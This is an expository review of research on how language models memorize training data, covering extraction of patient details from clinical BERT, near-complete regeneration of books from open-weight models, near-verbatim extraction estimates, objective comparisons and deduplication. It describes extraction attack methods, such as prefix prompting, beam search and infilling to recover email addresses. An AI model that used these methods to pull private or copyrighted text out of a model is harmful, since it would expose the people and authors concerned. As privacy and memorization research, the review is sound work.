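A 355-million-parameter next-token model learned to predict the nouns and numbers in its training text sooner than the verbs and adjectives. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that names and numbers help a model recognize a particular passage. To test this, they put a unique number at the start of every training example for a 125-million-parameter model. The model memorized faster than one trained without these numbers, even when both had the same enlarged vocabulary. This fits the lookup-table account, in which recall depends on a context that identifies one passage.

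### Attempts to extract personal details from BERT

Hospitals may want to share BERT models trained on patients' records, so they have a practical reason to ask what those models retain. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues continued BERT's masked-word training on 1.2 million notes from an intensive-care database. Patients' names had been removed from the database, so the researchers inserted invented ones. They then tried to recover the medical conditions of 27,906 named patients from the model.

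The researchers' simplest test used the sentence "Mr. [name] is a patient with" followed by masked tokens. They measured how probable the model considered each condition and calculated the chance that it ranked a condition the patient had above one the patient didn't have. Random guessing would give 50%. The larger of the two main models reached 65% when the researchers took the conditions from billing codes, but ranking conditions by how common they were gave 93%.

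Few notes contained a name, so the model had few examples linking names to conditions. The researchers therefore trained another version only on sentences that stated each patient's name and conditions in the same form as the test. Even this version didn't reliably recover the associations. Using conditions extracted from the notes, it reached 78%, below the 93% for ranking conditions by frequency. For conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, it reached 57%, compared with 79% for frequency.

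The researchers also adapted the method that had worked on GPT-2. They generated 500,000 samples from each model and ranked the names in them by how much more probable they were under the clinical model than under standard BERT. Among the top 100 names from the model trained on ordinary notes, 16 belonged to patients. Standard BERT had never trained on the notes, yet 34 of its top 100 names belonged to patients, because common names match some patients by chance. When the researchers put the patient's name at the start of every sentence in the training notes, 84 of the top 100 names belonged to patients. BERT can therefore retain names that occur often enough, although software that mistook ordinary words for names may have inflated these counts.

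The ordinary clinical model generated some sentences that named both a patient and a condition. The patient had the condition in 23.5% of these sentences, compared with 12.2% for standard BERT. Lehman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had memorized facts about these patients or had only learned which conditions are common in intensive care, and they warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

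A second study, *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models* (Diera, Lell and colleagues, 2022), found even less. The researchers further trained BERT on company emails and blog posts. They generated 20,000 samples from each version of the model and searched them for names of people, organizations and places, as well as numbers and sums of money, that occurred in the emails or posts. They never recovered more than 10% of these details. On the emails, the highest rate, 9.3%, came from the original BERT, which hadn't been trained on them. Nearly all of the matches could therefore be chance, since the model can produce common names and places that also appear in the emails.

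This study is weak evidence about masked-word prediction. The extra training taught BERT to sort messages into categories without training it to predict the words in them. The researchers then reattached BERT's original word-prediction layer to generate text. The result suggests that this kind of later training adds little verbatim memorization, but it can't show how much BERT memorized during pretraining.

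Both studies also had to make BERT generate text, which it does badly, and they looked for names or medical facts rather than whole passages. Diera and colleagues suggest that BERT's small size is the most likely reason it leaked less than GPT-2. They also suggest its training objective as a possible reason, but their experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Recent research on GPT-style models has moved from measuring average rates of memorization to testing particular works, partly because of copyright lawsuits. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several of the models' developers had used for training. The researchers chose half the books at random and picked the rest to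 include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by writers who were suing Meta.

The study moved a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time. At each position, it used the first 50 tokens as the prefix and calculated the probability that the model would generate the exact next 50. A continuation counted as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fell inside at least one extractable continuation.

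Two controls supported this threshold. The researchers ran the test on Phi 4, which its developers did not train on whole copyrighted books. In the book whose results they describe in detail, the model could complete only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, that it had probably seen elsewhere. They also tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of these novels, no other continuation had a probability as high as $10^{-15}$.

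Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, could complete only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. But it had memorized nearly all of a few books, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how coverage changes with the minimum probability for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Both books were in the training data of all three models.

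| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

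All of these models learned by next-token prediction, so the objective can't explain why one reproduces most of *Harry Potter* and another almost none of it, or why the same model memorized one novel and not another. Popular books probably have more copies and quotations elsewhere in the training data, so models would train on their text more often. The researchers considered this when choosing part of their sample, but they did not count the copies.

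Size alone doesn't explain how much of a book a model memorizes. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but had far lower coverage of *Harry Potter*. For *The Alchemist*, a randomly chosen book that turned out to be a bestseller, Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage, while two similarly sized models from other developers, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had 3.9% and 5.8% respectively. Their developers have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3, so the training data for these two models may have included less of the book. Later Llama models typically memorized more than earlier ones of similar size.

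Longer prefixes revealed more memorized text, as in the GPT-Neo experiments. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Some parts of other books stayed below the extraction threshold at every prefix length tested.

High coverage doesn't necessarily mean that someone could extract the whole book from the model, because every window starts with 50 tokens of the real text. To test whether the model could reproduce the book without these repeated prompts, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate *Harry Potter* 50 tokens at a time, prompting each step with its own earlier output. They used beam search, a method that keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of one. When the model's output ended at the close of a chapter, their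 program inserted the next chapter heading. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

These studies tested models that continue text, not chatbots trained to answer users. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that later fine-tuning can make a chat model recite text it had stopped reciting.

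### Counting near-verbatim copies

Exact tests reject a continuation that differs by a single comma, even though such a copy raises the same privacy and copyright concerns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, developed a test that allows small differences. They counted how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the true continuation, and accepted up to five such edits in 50 tokens. The quantity they wanted was the total probability of all acceptable outputs:

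$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v:\,d(v,s)\le\varepsilon} p(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

Here $s$ is the true continuation, $v$ is a possible output, $d$ is the number of edits between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the number allowed. With no edits allowed, this is the ordinary probability $p_z$ of the exact text.

This sum has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token continuation gives more than a trillion possible outputs. Random sampling is also too slow, since a reliable estimate of a 0.1% probability needs about 100,000 samples.

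The researchers used beam search to look for the most probable continuations. At each step, their program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. At the end it has up to 800 continuations and the exact probability of each. It adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true text. This total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other continuations within five edits. The search works well for memorized text because a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% must consist almost entirely of tokens that the model ranks near the top.

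They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 passages from the Wikipedia articles in its training data:

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most permissive test found more than four times as many matching passages as the strictest one. When the researchers ran the same tests on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, the match rates stayed near zero, so the additional matches were mostly memorized text rather than lucky guesses.

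The difference was larger for *The Great Gatsby*. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the book failed the exact test but passed when the researchers allowed up to five edits. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's 40 most probable choices. Across the 1,606 passages, the model had an average 8.6% chance of producing a copy within five edits, and for one passage the chance was 86%. Many of the edits concerned punctuation, spacing or spelling. The model may have trained on several editions of the novel, in which case it could be reproducing one edition accurately while the researchers compared its output with another.

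Larger models had more of these hidden cases (Llama 2 7B had only 76), so exact tests underestimate memorization more in large models than in small ones, at least for this book. For *The Great Gatsby*, the exact wording made up a smaller share of the total probability in larger models, whereas for Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2, its share was very low at every model size but rose slightly with size.

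Cooper and colleagues ran these tests only on next-token models. The fill-in tests for T5 are just as strict, since a model that restores 29 of 30 missing tokens scores the same as one that restores none. If near-copies counted for both kinds of model, the gap could therefore be quite different from 53.6% against 3.5%.

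## Experiments that change the objective and hold the rest fixed

GPT-Neo and T5 were trained on different text, so the gap that Carlini and colleagues found between them can't be attributed to the objective alone. In 2026, three groups made fairer comparisons by training or fine-tuning models on the same text with different objectives. In all three studies, ordinary next-token training led to more exact recall on prefix tests, by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. In one study, its lead over the better of two diffusion models shrank by about half when the test also showed the text after the missing passage.

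### Fill-in-the-middle against left-to-right training

Von Arx and Dieudonné changed the least between their two models. They trained both, using the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 architecture, in one pass over about 103 billion tokens from the same sources. About 95% was web text, and the rest was excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They trained one model on all the text in its original order. For the other, they rearranged half of the web documents and all of the book excerpts for fill-in-the-middle training, which moves a random middle piece to the end. They cut each copy of an excerpt at its own random points.

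The researchers chose excerpts that the models were unlikely to know already, so that recall would come only from the planted copies. They ran candidates through a model trained only on the web text and kept the excerpt from each book that this model predicted worst, leaving out extreme cases such as indexes and scanning errors. After removing near-duplicates, they divided the remaining 33,720 excerpts of 4,096 tokens into 12 groups that were equally hard to predict on average. Each group had a different exposure count between 1 and 128. Fill-in-the-middle training still scores all the pieces of a document, so both models made the same number of scored predictions on each excerpt.

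The prefix test used ten windows from each excerpt, or 337,200 in total. Each window had a 100-token prompt and a 32-token continuation.

| Measure | Left-to-right | Fill-in-the-middle |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with at least a 0.1% chance of exact recall | 3,279 | 2,230 |
| Average overlap between output and true text (0 to 1) | 0.190 | 0.198 |
| True tokens among the model's 40 most probable choices | 86.2% | 87.1% |

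Left-to-right training made about 1.5 times as many windows extractable as fill-in-the-middle training, but still only 1% of all windows. The fill-in-the-middle model did slightly better on the two measures that count partial recall. It more often gave the true text a moderate probability, while the left-to-right model more often gave a complete continuation a high one. In one window, the left-to-right model had a 59% chance of reciting the continuation, compared with 0.06% for the fill-in-the-middle model. In another, the fill-in-the-middle model had a 20% chance, compared with 0.02% for the left-to-right model, but that continuation was mostly spaces and numbers from a color chart.

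The result also depended on how many times the model saw a text. With left-to-right training, extraction rose quickly over the first exposures and then leveled off. With fill-in-the-middle training, extraction stayed low at first but grew roughly in proportion to the number of exposures, and it eventually exceeded the left-to-right level. This took more exposures for longer continuations. Von Arx and Dieudonné are inconsistent about which model had higher extraction of 32-token continuations after 128 exposures. They report the fill-in-the-middle model ahead in one place and the left-to-right model ahead in another.

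Their explanation is that left-to-right training presents every copy of a passage the same way, which concentrates probability on a few long continuations. Fill-in-the-middle training splits each copy at different points, so the model learns to continue the passage from many contexts. It can then recover parts of more passages, but it assigns less probability to any one long continuation.

But the copies differ less than this may suggest. The chance that at least one of two random cuts in a 4,096-token excerpt falls inside a given 132-token window is only about 6%, so the prompt and continuation stayed together and in order in nearly every copy. In about a third of the copies, on average, the window was in the opening piece, so all the text before it was unchanged too. In most of the others, the window came after a gap in the earlier text, or after text that belongs later in the excerpt.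 If varied contexts explain the result, the relevant variation must be mainly in distant text or in the window's position.

Position affects recall. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that the benefit of a longer prefix depends heavily on where the prefix sits in the model's context window. Von Arx and Dieudonné likewise found much more recall at the start of an excerpt than at random points within it. A 100-token prompt at the start contains everything in the excerpt up to that point, while a prompt taken from further in lacks the hundreds or thousands of tokens that normally came before it in training.

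The researchers also tested the fill-in-the-middle model in its own format, with a total of 100 visible tokens before and after the gap. Recall depended mainly on the text before the gap. Moving all 100 tokens from after the gap to before it raised the share of true tokens among the model's top 40 choices from 77.6% to 85.5% and lowered its perplexity on the missing text from 60 to 28. For excerpts with 128 exposures, the researchers then replaced the text on one side with an unrelated passage from another book. Replacing the text after the gap lowered recall somewhat, while replacing the text before it nearly eliminated recall.

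This makes sense because a fill-in-the-middle model still writes from left to right, even when it has already read the ending. Without the words just before the gap, it has little indication of where the missing text should start. The ordinary prompt did not put the fill-in-the-middle model at a disadvantage in the main comparison, even though the model had seen the book excerpts only in rearranged form. With the same 100-token prefix, its top 40 choices included slightly fewer of the true tokens in its own format than with an ordinary prompt.

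The two models performed almost equally on eight standard tests, though the left-to-right model predicted Wikipedia text a little better (perplexity of 25.3 against 27.0). The researchers trained only one model of each kind at this size. They also trained a pair of 1-billion-parameter models, which reproduced too little text verbatim for a stable comparison of exact extraction but showed the same pattern on partial overlap.

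### The same pretraining, then one pass over company email

Fill-in-the-middle models still predict the next token. Luo and colleagues (2026) instead compared a next-token model with a masked diffusion model. Both had 1.1 billion parameters and the same tokenizer, and the researchers pretrained both with the same setup on SlimPajama, a public text corpus. They then trained each model for one pass over the Enron emails, a collection of messages from an American energy company.

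To test recall, the researchers took 3,000 texts containing an email address and 3,000 containing a phone number. They gave the model the 100 tokens before the address or number, which it then had to reproduce exactly. An item counted as memorized if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it within 10,000 tries, which requires a chance per try ($p_z$) of about 0.007%. They also reported results for a 99% threshold. They ran the same test on LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, after the same pass over the emails.

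| Model | Tokens filled per step | Addresses, 50% chance | Addresses, 99% chance | Phone numbers, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, 1.1B | One | 213 | 139 | 5 |
| Masked diffusion, 1.1B | One | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Masked diffusion, 1.1B | All at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8B | One | 179 | 122 | 23 |
| LLaDA, 8B | All at once | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The next-token model recalled 13 times as many addresses as the diffusion model of the same size. LLaDA recalled slightly fewer addresses than the small next-token model, even though it is seven times as large and had trained on about 150 times as many tokens. It recalled more phone numbers than that model. LLaDA's developers have not released its pretraining data, so it may have already trained on some of these emails. Among the smaller diffusion models, the number of addresses recalled rose with size, from 2 at 170 million parameters to 10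 at 629 million and 16 at 1.1 billion.

Luo and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because next-token training resembles the prefix test, while random masking interferes with learning long unbroken stretches of text.

Some of the 213 addresses may be good guesses. Company addresses often follow a fixed pattern, so a model that has learned the pattern could work out an address from a name in the prompt, even though the researchers removed prompts that contained other email addresses. Their unseen-text control covered only the diffusion models, which restored Enron text with higher probability than text from a collection of spam. Spam is written differently from office email, so this comparison doesn't fully separate memorization from predictability.

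### Why filling fewer tokens at a time raises exact recall

LLaDA recalled 179 addresses when it filled in one token per step and 9 when it filled in all the tokens at once, with the same parameters. When a diffusion model fills several gaps in one step, it chooses each token independently of the others. Suppose a model has memorized two equally likely names for the same place in a text, Anna Lee and Omar Diaz. If it fills in both words at once, it has a 50% chance of choosing "Anna" and a separate 50% chance of choosing "Lee", so it writes "Anna Lee" only 25% of the time and mixes the two names half the time. If it fills in the first word before the second, it always follows "Anna" with "Lee", so it writes "Anna Lee" 50% of the time.

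Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the model fills the hidden tokens in $N$ steps, and $\Delta_k$ is the set of positions it fills in step $k$, its chance of restoring passage $z$ exactly is

$$p_z(N)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}\;\prod_{i\in\Delta_k} p(z_i \mid \text{true tokens visible before step } k)$$

A finer schedule fills the tokens in the same order as a coarser one but splits some of the steps into smaller ones. The model therefore has at least as many true tokens as context each time it fills a position. The theorem assumes that more correct context never lowers the probability of restoring a hidden token correctly. Every factor in the product is then at least as large under the finer schedule, so $p_z$ is too. Errors along the way don't affect the argument, because a single error rules out exact recall.

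The assumption is reasonable on average but can fail for particular passages. Suppose a training document misquotes a proverb as "A stitch in time saves ten". More of the sentence as context raises the probability a model assigns to "nine" as the last word, unless the model has memorized the misquotation.

The researchers checked the effect on 200 patterns of gaps that the 1.1-billion-parameter model could fill correctly in a single step more than 1% of the time. For each pattern, they ran the model 10,000 times with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps and with one token per step. The typical success rate rose with the number of steps. This supports the theorem for text the model had memorized fairly well, but the researchers didn't test the assumption on text it had barely memorized.

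Luo and colleagues describe next-token generation as the limiting case, because it also produces one token at a time, and suggest that it is an upper limit for exact recall. But the theorem compares different ways of running the same model, so it doesn't prove that next-token models store more than diffusion models. The theorem also keeps the order of tokens fixed, so it doesn't show that filling in tokens from left to right is best.

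### Tests that show the text on both sides

In their main comparisons, both studies gave their models only the text before the missing part. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Yihan Wang and N. Asokan argue that such tests underestimate what diffusion models store. They fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream 7B, and one next-token model, Llama 2 7B, for five passes over 10,000 Enron emails. They then measured the share of the email addresses each model could restore exactly.

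| Text the model could use | Llama 2 7B | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the address only | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| Before it, with later text used to choose among 16 completions | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| Both sides, filling the gap directly | Not possible | 40.5% | 10.8% |

On the prefix test, Llama 2 restored about twice as many addresses as LLaDA and 12 times as many as Dream. When given the text on both sides of an address, LLaDA restored more than Llama 2 had on the prefix test. But researchers can also use the later text to compare a next-token model's completions, and with this help Llama 2 again restored more than LLaDA.

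The two diffusion models differed from each other more than LLaDA differed from Llama 2. Their order was reversed on phone numbers, where Dream restored 35.8% and LLaDA 28.9% when given text on both sides. Comparing one next-token model with one diffusion model could therefore give very different results depending on the diffusion model chosen. Wang and Asokan say that a strictly fair comparison is difficult because the models' architectures and earlier training differ.

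LLaDA's results also varied widely with the form of the test, and the same fine-tuned model could score anywhere from about 2% to 40%. In one set of tests, the model saw 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and had to produce an address from the hidden half. It recovered 1.95% of the addresses when shown the first 50 tokens, 2.20% when shown the last 50, and 6.33% when shown the first 25 and the last 25. These tests are much harder than filling in a single address, since the model must also write the text around it.

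The pattern was similar for ordinary text. After fine-tuning on 10,000 sequences from the Pile, LLaDA restored 0.18% of passages exactly from their first 50 tokens, and 0.41% from 25 tokens at each end. With 70 visible tokens, the rates were 0.38% and 0.90%. Llama 2 was not tested this way.

Diffusion models can also fill in text that comes before the visible part. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on 10,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The models reproduced between 10% and 11% of the answers exactly when given the instruction. When given only the answer, LLaDA reproduced 3.4% of the instructions and Dream 1.8%. A next-token model has no direct way to do this second task, so it would score zero however much it had memorized.

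Guessing is an unlikely explanation for the email addresses LLaDA restored in the tests with 50 visible tokens, because the fine-tuned model recovered at most 0.12% of the addresses in Enron emails it had never seen. For the 40.5% figure, the only comparison was with the original LLaDA, which scored 1.4%. This is a weaker control because the original model hadn't learned how the company formed its addresses. The fine-tuned model might have worked some of them out from names in signatures. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, so most of the increase in LLaDA's score on those after fine-tuning, from 0.3% to 28.9%, must be memorization.

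Wang and Asokan also varied how LLaDA generated its answers. Recall of addresses rose with the number of steps, as Luo and colleagues' theorem predicts, but it also depended on the order in which LLaDA filled the gap. Recall fell when the researchers made the model work in small blocks from left to right, which is closer to the way a next-token model writes. When LLaDA could work on the whole gap, recall was higher if it kept the tokens it was most confident about than if it chose at random which to keep.

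### How much of the gap comes from the test

If a model can restore a passage under any test, and could not have guessed it, the model must have stored that passage. A prefix test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model has stored, and the bound is looser for diffusion models. LLaDA's score rose by 24 percentage points when it could see the text on both sides of the address. Unless guessing explains the increase, the prefix test missed most of the addresses LLaDA could restore.

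About half of the difference between Llama 2 and LLaDA comes from how they were tested. Llama 2 led by 19.6 points when both models saw only the earlier text, and by 9.4 points when each used later text in the way that suited it best. This is a rough estimate, because Llama 2 had 16 attempts at each address and LLaDA filled the gap once. The test with text on both sides also used a different mix of passages from the other tests.

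This estimate can't be generalized to all diffusion models. When both models could use later text, Llama 2's lead over Dream grew from 33 points to 39, although the ratio between their scores fell from 12 to less than 5. Luo and colleagues never tested whether their models could restore an address given the text on both sides, so an unknown share of the 13-fold gap they found may come from text that their diffusion model had stored but failed to produce.

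Each model does best on tests that resemble its training, so no single test is neutral between the two objectives. For privacy, the best test depends on what text an outsider is likely to have. The prefix test fits someone who knows only how a message begins. Someone with a copy of the message in which the addresses are blacked out has the text on both sides of each address, and may recover much more from a diffusion model than the prefix test would.

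A neutral comparison would also need to count partial recall. In the fill-in-the-middle study, the left-to-right model produced more exact continuations but scored slightly lower on overlap. A researcher using only one of these measures could have concluded that either objective retains more, depending on the measure.

### Equal passes and unequal numbers of scored tokens

Even on a neutral test, the comparison would have been uneven, because the same number of passes did not make the models predict the same number of tokens. In one pass over the emails, Luo and colleagues' next-token model had to predict every token of an address, while their diffusion model had to predict half of them on average. The chance that a single pass hides every token of an eight-token address is only one in nine. If such an address appeared once in the emails, it most likely contained at least one token that the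 diffusion model never had to predict.

After the five passes that Wang and Asokan used, the probability that the model has had to predict each of the eight tokens at least once rises to 83%. This may help explain why the gap was 13-fold in one study and about twofold for LLaDA in the other. The studies also differed in model size, earlier training and the threshold for counting an address as memorized, so we can't be certain that the number of passes explains the difference. Von Arx and Dieudonné matched the number of scored predictions and found a gap of only 1.5-fold, but their fill-in-the-middle training also differs much less from ordinary next-token training.

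None of the three studies trained a diffusion model for twice as many passes to make up for the difference. Other researchers have compared the objectives over many passes, but they measured overfitting (a rising loss on unseen text) rather than recitation. Their results can still help show whether the number of scored predictions is enough to explain why masked models fit repeated text more slowly.

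In a small experiment, Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a next-token model and a masked diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The next-token model's loss on unseen stories was lowest after 14,000 steps and then rose. The diffusion model's loss was still falling when training ended at 20,000 steps, but it may not have trained long enough to overfit. By then it had made about 3.3 scored predictions of each token on average, while the next-token model had already made 4.6 by step 14,000. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and Vicentino trained each model only once.

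A much larger experiment shows that the number of scored predictions can't be the whole explanation. In *Dual-objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 50 models with the same architecture and 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens in total. Some models trained on 32 billion different tokens, and others made up to 128 passes through a smaller set. The researchers also varied the proportions of next-token prediction and masked diffusion in training.

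Next-token training led to overfitting after more than about 32 passes over the same text. On nine standard tests, scored so that random guessing gets 0%, the purely next-token model averaged 9.4% after 128 passes, compared with 26.1% for one that never saw the same text twice. The purely masked diffusion model didn't overfit even after 128 passes. By then it had made about 64 scored predictions of each token, twice as many as a next-token model makes in 32 passes.

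With 128 passes, the best result (19.1%) came from a mixed model that used next-token prediction for one eighth of its training, or 16 next-token passes and 112 masked ones. Samuel and Charpentier found that models overfitted when the next-token part alone exceeded about 32 passes, and they recommend about 16 when data are scarce. Here too, the masked passes seem to have added little to overfitting, although the model had to predict every token dozens of times in them.

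One possible reason is that masking keeps changing the context of each token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which also used the same architecture and data for both objectives, describes masked training as learning to predict tokens in a vast number of orders, including left to right.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this idea while keeping next-token prediction. They trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 passes over 75 million tokens of web text. In some versions, they changed part of the text the model could see but still had it predict every original token. The table shows when each version had its lowest loss on unseen text.

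| Change to the training text | Pass with the lowest loss | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4.015 |
| 15% of visible tokens masked | 28 | 3.910 |
| 30% of visible tokens masked | 40 | 3.923 |
| 15% of visible tokens replaced at random | 28 | 3.841 |
| Half of the sequences reversed | 32 | 3.910 |
| Half of the sequences rearranged for fill-in-the-middle | 16 | 3.947 |

Masking or replacing part of the context delayed overfitting even though the number of scored tokens stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that hiding context slows fitting for reasons other than having fewer scored tokens. The delay would probably differ under other training settings. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found, for example, that weight decay also changes how much next-token models overfit.

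Fill-in-the-middle training was the exception. The model reached its lowest loss at the same pass as the unmodified one, and by pass 40 its loss was higher. Chen and colleagues think this is because the rearranged text is too different from the ordinary text used in the test. Another possible reason is that rearranging a document in three pieces leaves the same words just before nearly every token, whereas masking 15% of the tokens changes those nearby words on almost every pass.

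## Choices about the data that reduce verbatim retention

Memorizing a passage lowers the training loss only if the passage appears again, so developers can change the data to make memorization less useful without changing the loss function. They can remove repeated copies, add other text so that the copies make up a smaller share of the data, move them to a different point in training or in the model's input, or reword them. Each of these methods can reduce exact recall, but none protects all of the text.

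### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes repeated text from the data before training starts. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes two methods that Katherine Lee and colleagues used in a widely followed 2022 paper. One, the exact method, removes strings of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once. To find them, a program builds a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Sorting puts repeated strings next to each other.

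The approximate method looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words and compares the two sets of sequences, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair of documents in a web corpus would take far too long, so developers estimate the similarity with MinHash. A hash function gives each sequence an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate from a short list of numbers.

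Lee's team found that both methods reduced memorization. According to *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, also in 2022, found that deduplication made extraction attacks less successful.

Carlini and colleagues ran prefix tests on three 1.5-billion-parameter models from Lee's team: one trained on the unmodified web corpus C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token strings. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained without repeated strings reproduced 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on unmodified C4.

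Deduplication made models less likely to recite passages with up to about 100 copies, but did not help for those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies were still the most likely to be recited. The researchers suspect that deduplication missed some copies, since no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text catches every variant. A method that misses 5% of variants would leave one variant of a passage that had 20 and 20 variants of a passage that had 400.

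The developers of the OPT models also removed duplicates, which may be why these models recited much less of the Pile than GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues suggest that careful data preparation may reduce memorization, or that small differences between two datasets may change which passages a model memorizes. They couldn't tell which explanation was right without access to OPT's training data. A passage that OPT's developers had left out altogether would also count as not memorized, so OPT's low score is weak evidence that deduplication reduces memorization.

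Deduplication also doesn't prevent the repetition that comes from training on the same data more than once. If a developer removes every duplicate and then makes seven passes through the data, the model still sees each passage seven times. Larger models may need stricter limits on the number of passes. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters needed about 64, 32 and 16 exposures, respectively, before they recited substantial amounts of text. The paper extrapolates from just these three model sizes that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three exposures.

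### Near-copies that survive

Small edits can hide a copy from both methods. For example, if two 1,000-word documents differ in nine widely spaced words, their Jaccard similarity over 13-word sequences is 0.79, which is below a cut-off of 0.8. The exact method misses a copy that has no run of 50 unchanged tokens. In their 2024 experiments, Shilov and colleagues found that four evenly spaced changes to a 100-token passage were enough to avoid removal.

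A near-copy matters if training on it strengthens the model's memory of the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this effect in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They continued the training of four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on data that contained invented 100-token passages and altered copies of them. They then tested how accurately the models' probabilities distinguished these passages from similar unseen ones, and calculated how many exact copies would have given the same accuracy. The table shows the value of one altered copy for GPT-Neo 1.3B, where an exact copy counts as 1.

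| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| Ten tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Order reversed for 10% of all pairs of tokens | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Half of the tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

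Two copies with a tenth of their words changed therefore increased memorization more than one exact copy did. Distinguishing seen from unseen passages is a weaker test than recitation, but tests of whether the models could approximately recite the passages showed a similar pattern.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 of its 100 tokens replaced at random, which badly distorts the meaning, was worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept more of the original word sequences than Llama's, which probably explains why they were worth more.

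Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already cut the original text by 49.6% by removing near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies. From a scan of 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 more copies within 14 edits and over 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French towns that differ only in the name and a few details.

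The researchers estimate that removing repeated 50-token strings would still leave about 2,500 near-copies of each passage within 20 edits. A near-copy at that distance contributes more than 0.3 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so if their effects add up, the 2,500 near-copies would have the effect of at least 750 exact copies. Near-copies like these may have allowed the model in *Train Once, Answer All* to complete passages whose exact copies researchers had removed.

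Removing repeated strings of 20 tokens instead of 50 would catch more near-copies, but it would also delete common phrases and quotations from the middle of documents, leaving gaps and discarding useful data. Searching a whole corpus for passages within a given number of edits of one another avoids some of this damage but takes much more computation.

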